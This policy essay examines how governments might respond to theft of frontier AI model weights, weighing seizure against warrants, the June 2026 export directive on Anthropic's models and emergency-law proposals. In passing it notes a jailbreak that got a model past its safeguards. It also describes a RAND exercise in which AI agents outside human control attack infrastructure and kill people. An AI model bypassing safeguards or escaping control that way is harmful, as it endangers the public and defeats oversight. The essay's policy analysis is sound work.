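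Officials can deal with most of this without taking over. They can insist that the developer suspend access to the weights for all but a few named people, and that someone from outside the security team check the logs. If the managers refuse, or seem to be involved, agents can copy the logs under a warrant. Uber's case supports having that power, but it is a weak argument for taking over the developer, because no official knew about the theft and so nobody would have ordered a takeover.

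Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seizure prevents 100 units of harm if the managers are destroying evidence and none if they aren't, but causes 20 units of harm through confusion either way. A warrant prevents 80 units if they are destroying evidence and causes 2 either way. The warrant is worth using if the chance that managers are destroying evidence is above 2.5 per cent. A seizure is better than a warrant only if that chance is above 90 per cent. Officials will seldom be that sure on the first day, and if they are, they can probably arrest the managers.

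### What a takeover would disrupt

Taking control of the developer would not get the files back from the thief. On the first day, the government can still close the connection, find where the files went and work out what the model can do, but it depends on the developer's engineers for all three. They know which machines held the weights and which keys would open the files. If armed agents remove them from the building, or half of them resign in protest, the response will be slower. Even the National Security Agency, which has many hackers of its own, reportedly gets help from Anthropic's engineers when it uses Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

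Taking control would also do a lot of damage if the first alarm turned out to be false, such as one set off by a misconfigured backup. By the time officials found out, they may have interrupted a service that hospitals and software companies rely on and scared other developers out of reporting their own suspicions. The effect on reporting could be worse, because the government mostly learns of thefts from the companies. If a developer expects a report to lead to a takeover, its lawyers will want to be very sure there was a theft before anyone calls the FBI.

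### Eighteen days in June

The closest thing to a test of such powers came in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, though nobody had reported a theft of their weights. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given only approved users access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says the letter applied "until further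 notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Approved users only |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for selected American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
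| 1 July | Back for the public | Anthropic discusses wider access with the government |

A second letter partially restored access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, after what Lutnick called "significant progress" in talks. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) notes that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5.

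Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* adds that the company had put in new guardrails against the reported method of bypassing its safeguards.

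### What was the directive for?

The letter of 12 June cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence, but didn't explain why these two models were dangerous. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

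The warning had come from Amazon, whose researchers had found the method. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, who had read the researchers' report. She said their prompts produced output that could help find flaws, along with test scripts that someone could turn into working demonstrations of an attack. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Both sides therefore accepted that a method existed but disagreed about how much it mattered.

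A second explanation appeared the next day. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Albergotti doesn't identify the group or explain how it may have got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

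An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, and Sacks publicly confirmed the dispute over the jailbreak. Nobody appears to have confirmed the Chinese access since. Such access isn't implausible, because contractors had obtained a key to the earlier Mythos Preview in April, before Anthropic shut them out. If a Chinese group did use Mythos in June, the shutdown would have ended that use unless the group also had the weights, which nobody has claimed.

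### A fast order with an uncertain legal basis

The government got its result the same evening. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member said Anthropic had had less than 90 minutes to comply. A single letter from one department was enough. The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't have to (S&P Global, 2026). Rep. Liccardo's office had asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation process the law requires for controls on emerging technologies.

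The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds two weak points in the order. The department relied on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict all foreigners. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control remote use, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

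No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* says the case ended after access returned. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore face the same choice between obeying at once and risking prosecution, and will almost certainly obey.

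IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials probably didn't mean to cut Europe off, and used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. If so, they aimed the order badly because they were rushed. They were worried about one jailbreak in Fable 5, but their order took two models away from every customer, including people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. Anthropic didn't object to the government having a power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to define that power in a transparent process based on technical facts.

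After a theft of weights, the same letter would achieve much less. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but the thief's copy would keep running. If Mythos 5 had been stolen, the thief would have had it for the 18 days when most defenders didn't. A thief would also ignore any requirement to get an export licence, even though sending weights abroad fits the ordinary meaning of an export far better than answering a question does.

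A bar on foreign nationals could hurt the response. Frontier developers employ many foreign engineers, and the people who know how the stolen model's storage works may be among them. Under the terms of 12 June, they would have had to stop working with the model that evening. The government took two weeks to lift the bar for Anthropic's staff, which would be far too late after a theft.

### Did allied evaluators lose access?

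The UK AI Security Institute had unusually good access before June. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April, and published findings six days after the announcement. The institute also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release.

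The institute probably lost both on 12 June, although no public statement settles this. The directive covered every foreign national, and four days later a British minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide, without saying whether the institute still had them. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

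The European Union lost Anthropic's offer to give its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, because the directive came before the two sides had agreed on terms. European officials then had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Techzine reports that ENISA got access in September, for defensive work only.

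Britain's difficulties continued after the controls ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that the institute didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its 1 September launch, though similar American organisations did. That account attributes the decision to Anthropic. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited press reports that the White House had dropped its own decision to stop British officials from testing advanced American models. It is unclear from these reports who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1.

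After a theft, the institute could still use its old findings to help assess the stolen model, but without access it couldn't answer new questions, such as whether the model could attack a particular make of hospital equipment. If the government restricts a stolen model, it should exempt allied testers in the first version of the order. The thief already has the model, so letting a few British officials keep their access adds very little risk.

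### Can a president seize a company?

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a strike was due to stop them. Truman argued that soldiers needed the steel. Little changed inside the mills, because Sawyer told the companies' own presidents to keep running them for the government.

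The companies sued at once, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. Lawyers today rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

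No statute clearly authorises a president to take over an AI developer. The government might argue that Congress has never considered the matter. The developer could answer that the original Defense Production Act did let the government requisition some property, and that Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A court might accept the government's argument in a real emergency, but a lawyer advising the president on the first night couldn't promise that it would. The government might also have to compensate the developer. In 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate a coal company for losses during a wartime takeover of its mine.

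*Youngstown* offers less protection in the first hours than it seems to. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and a government that seized a developer could copy all of the developer's models in a day.

### What the courts said about Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute earlier in 2026 was more directly about who controls a model. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, but instead labelled it a "supply chain risk", which discourages military contractors from using its products. Chatham House says no American company had received that label before.

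Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., and the early rulings differed. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label and a presidential order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products, because she thought the government was probably punishing the company for criticising it in public. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and the two sides were still in court in early July.

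The judges were deciding whether the government could exclude a company, so their rulings are little guide to whether it could take one over. Because Hegseth didn't carry out his threat, no court has decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Officials who tried this after a theft would be testing that use of the Act for the first time. They would have a much stronger legal case for using it to obtain computing power or security staff.

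### Control that outlasts the theft

A government that runs a frontier developer has far more power than it needs to investigate a theft. It controls all the developer's models, including unreleased ones and versions without blocking filters, and it can read what customers have typed. A leader who wants to watch political opponents normally needs many officials to help, and some of them will refuse or talk to a reporter. A capable model could do part of that work, so the leader would need fewer officials. Anthropic was able to refuse to let its models be used for domestic surveillance because it controlled them, and a company under government management couldn't refuse.

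The June directive suggests how such control might persist. It lasted 18 days, but by the time it ended Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releasing future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. OpenAI limited a new model to vetted partners at the administration's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards complained the same month about the government "picking the customers".

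Security agencies would also have their own reasons to keep a model they had started using. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing them to make sure no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. An agency that had used a seized model for a few months could cite that memorandum to justify keeping it.

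Private control concentrates power too. A few managers already decide what these models may do, and voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. That is a good argument for permanent public oversight, with rules that Congress has debated and courts can enforce, but a much weaker one for a takeover immediately after a theft, when a handful of officials would be making the rules as they went. An expiry date on the takeover would help, but it wouldn't remove any copies of the weights that agencies had made by then.

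Those copies would also be new targets for thieves. The NSA lost EternalBlue from its own collection of hacking tools, and a government network set up in a hurry might not protect a model any better than the developer did. Government investigators need the logs, the access records and a list of what the model can do. They can do nearly all of their work without the weights, which should stay where they are unless the developer can't secure them.

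## Do the urgent measures need emergency powers, or only preparation?

After a theft of model weights, the government can take almost every urgent measure without emergency powers, which are legal authorities that let the executive act faster or go further than ordinary law allows. Most of these measures involve sharing information or asking people to do what they are already free to do. Measures that force someone to act, such as sanctions or a takeover, can usually wait. But calling a hosting company saves time only if an official knows the number and somebody answers, so much of the work has to be done before a theft.

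### What ordinary law already allows

The times in this table are rough estimates and assume that officials have prepared.

| Urgent measure | Ordinary authority in the United States | Usual time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the weights leaving the developer | The developer controls its own network | Minutes | Officials have no clear power to order it |
| Watch an intruder on the developer's network | The developer can let investigators intercept a trespasser's communications | Hours | Doesn't cover employees with permitted access, though many have agreed to monitoring |
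| Keep a host's records | Preservation request | Minutes to send, hours or days to carry out | No deadline in hours |
| Disconnect a rented server | The host's terms of service, or a search warrant | Minutes if the host agrees, hours with a warrant | An unwilling host can cause delay |
| Read the files on the server | Search warrant | Hours | Without one, a host can usually hand them over only if someone is in danger of death or serious injury |
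| Warn laboratories and software makers | No special authority needed | Minutes to a day | The law that protects companies from lawsuits keeps expiring |
| Tell allies | Existing intelligence and police agreements | Hours | Classification |
| Arrest a suspect before a flight | Criminal complaint and arrest warrant | Same day | Needs probable cause |
| Freeze payments | Sanctions order of 2015 | Days | Relies on an emergency power already in force |

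Officials have already used ordinary criminal law against a suspected insider. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Asset freezes do depend on an emergency power. They rely on the national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in a 2015 order. Presidents have renewed it every year since, so officials wouldn't need a new declaration.

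Force becomes urgent if a developer or host refuses to cooperate while the weights are still moving, but even then an emergency order might gain little over a warrant. Suppose an uncooperative host is passing on a one-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second, which takes 22 hours. An emergency order that takes effect after three hours would stop the transfer at 14 per cent, and a warrant after eight hours would stop it at 36 per cent. Either way, the thief probably couldn't use the model. At 1 gigabit per second the transfer takes 2.2 hours, so the order and the warrant would both come too late. The order would matter most between about 280 and 740 megabits per second, where the transfer would finish after the order took effect but before the warrant did.

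The police can also act before they have a warrant if evidence is about to disappear. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that officers could keep a man out of his home for about two hours so that he couldn't destroy marijuana while they got a warrant. Prosecutors could argue that agents may likewise disconnect a server and guard it until a judge decides whether they can search it.

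Congress could close most of the remaining gaps with ordinary legislation. For example, it could require developers to report stolen weights, and let hosting companies share a suspected thief's files with the government even if nobody is in physical danger yet.

Britain has a broader emergency law, but it might not apply to a theft. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations that requisition property or ban activities if the need is urgent and existing law may be too slow or too weak. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or consist of war or terrorism that threatens national security. A spy's quiet theft may not meet any of these conditions until someone is about to use the model. British officials would probably start with ordinary powers too. In an urgent case, a minister can authorise an intelligence agency to hack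 into a computer before a senior judge reviews the decision, which must happen within three working days.

### What the proposals ask for

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes stolen weights among its three main scenarios. In that scenario, a developer plans to pause work on a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards, but a foreign state copies the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. Wasil and colleagues think the government has "few options" by then, so they concentrate on prevention.

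They mostly want staff, contacts and practice for the response. They recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, a preparedness office modelled on the White House's pandemic office, regular drills, and written plans with flowcharts and phone numbers. They also consider stronger powers, such as moving the most dangerous research into a national laboratory, and suggest the government may need advance authority to shut down a data centre quickly.

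The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls for a lead agency, an industry centre for sharing threat information, and faster delivery of intelligence to developers. None of these needs an emergency power. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report on AI systems that escape human control, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also favour exercises and clear rules for raising the alarm. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting, which would be a new legal duty but not an emergency power.

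Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has published a proposal to give the government more authority, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). The proposal would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat. If an event weakened a claim in that case, they would have 24 hours to report it to an agency that can be reached at any time. The agency would coordinate containment, investigate the causes with access to the model, and order developers to improve their security.

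Ortega bases the deadline on those in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on severity. The regime covers only publicly released models, so it would not cover the theft of an unreleased one. The theft of a released model would qualify if the developer's case relied on filters that the thief can leave behind. The power to investigate would be useful in the weeks after a theft. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In the first hours, Ortega's agency would mainly answer the phone and bring people together, which an existing agency could do now.

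China already has a general emergency law and a national plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) still focus on preparation in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers decide in advance what to do when a model becomes dangerous. They compare these requirements to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. One of their suggestions for responding to an emergency is to suspend access to the model, which would have no effect on a thief's copy.

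The boldest American proposal, a House bill that members of both parties introduced in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, has the same weakness. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan AI laws but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

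### How officials fared in a simulated crisis

In spring 2025 RAND began running exercises on how senior officials might handle an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one two-hour scenario. Each time, between 11 and 14 people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Officials filled every place only in the last run.

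At the first meeting, players learned that a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. At the second, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. The scenario involved no stolen weights, but the players had to respond before they knew who was responsible, as a government would after a theft.

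They couldn't settle on a policy towards China. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They also didn't know which systems to shut down or whether the government could do it. But they could agree on "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. After a theft, preserving logs and warning other laboratories are also no-regret steps.

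RAND then listed seven capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, including secure communications, rapid analysis of AI models, a back channel to China, and a way to work with companies to shut down particular systems they run. Neither list includes a new emergency law, although some forced shutdowns might need one. This is weak evidence that officials already have enough power, because RAND was studying information, capabilities and plans, not legal authority.

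Exercises like this can reveal what officials don't know and where they disagree, but not how well a government would perform, because nobody has to wake a lawyer or persuade a reluctant hosting company. RAND also fitted two meetings, set a week apart in the scenario, into two hours, so we can learn little from the exercise about the first night. Officials preparing for a theft could learn more by phoning a real host on a Sunday, asking it to disconnect a test server, and timing how long that takes.

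### What has to exist before a theft

These preparations would probably save the most time:

- A duty officer at the developer and another in the government, both available at any hour. The developer's officer needs permission to close connections without asking the chief executive, and the government's needs permission to send preservation requests and call allies.
- An agreed format for warnings, which lawyers on both sides have already approved.
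- Logs that go back about 18 months, because a year's worth would miss the start of an average intrusion with the BRICKSTORM backdoor.
- Secure channels that don't run through the developer's network, such as separate phones and a printed list of numbers.
- Rehearsals, some of them unannounced and at night.

The government needs staff for all of this, and it has few people who know frontier models well. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article, puts the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that in November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed more money and protection for staffing at CISA. A bill introduced that month would make developers give the NSA access to their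 most powerful models before release, so if someone stole one, the agency would already know what it could do.

### What Washington has added since September

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Delo points out that the voluntary accord sets no deadlines and doesn't require companies to notify regulators of incidents. Its auditors could still help by checking whether a developer's logs would survive an intrusion. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, an executive at a data-storage company calls for locked-down copies of logs and tested recovery procedures. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but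 intruders do delete logs.

The companies have since promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, adds that they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). No federal law requires developers to comply, and the force isn't a regulator. Clayton said it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The force's recommendations are due in February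 2027, and they would be more useful after a theft if they explicitly covered stolen weights and gave developers a number to call at night.

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, including drills, severity scores and channels for outsiders to report problems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover incidents caused by an AI system. Theft of weights by an outsider is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, although many of the same preparations would help. So by early December the government had started building a reporting system but hadn't yet made reporting mandatory.

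### Would a government without emergency powers invent worse ones?

The main argument for emergency powers is that officials under pressure who lack them will stretch a law written for something else. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when its export-control directive took two models away from defenders. Lawmakers drafting a power without that pressure could have limited it to the actual danger and exempted the people repairing software.

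Standing authority can also save time. On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration already had the power to close American airspace, so nobody had to look for a legal basis first. Ortega notes that the agency closed it within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. About 4,500 aircraft then landed safely. The comparison fits a theft only partly, because controllers could speak to the pilots, while no official can give orders to whoever holds a stolen model.

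The argument for emergency powers is strongest when a developer or host refuses to disconnect a machine. Congress could let a designated official order the company to disconnect specified machines and preserve their data if there is good reason to believe the machines hold or are sending stolen frontier weights. The order would end after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the company could challenge it immediately. The order wouldn't let officials run the developer, copy its models or cut off its customers. The government should pay for losses from mistaken orders, which would also give officials a reason to be careful.

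A time limit does little to restrain officials who can extend it themselves. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires no one else's approval. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, as Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency he had declared to build a border wall. Britain's 2004 Act is stricter. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

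The law that creates the American power to disconnect machines should also expire every few years, so that Congress has to review how officials have used it. Congress can miss the renewal date, as it has with the law on sharing threat information, but officials could still ask a judge for a warrant to disconnect machines. A lapse in the information-sharing law, however, can delay urgent warnings. Congress should therefore put expiry dates on powers that force people to act, and make the protection for sharing warnings permanent.
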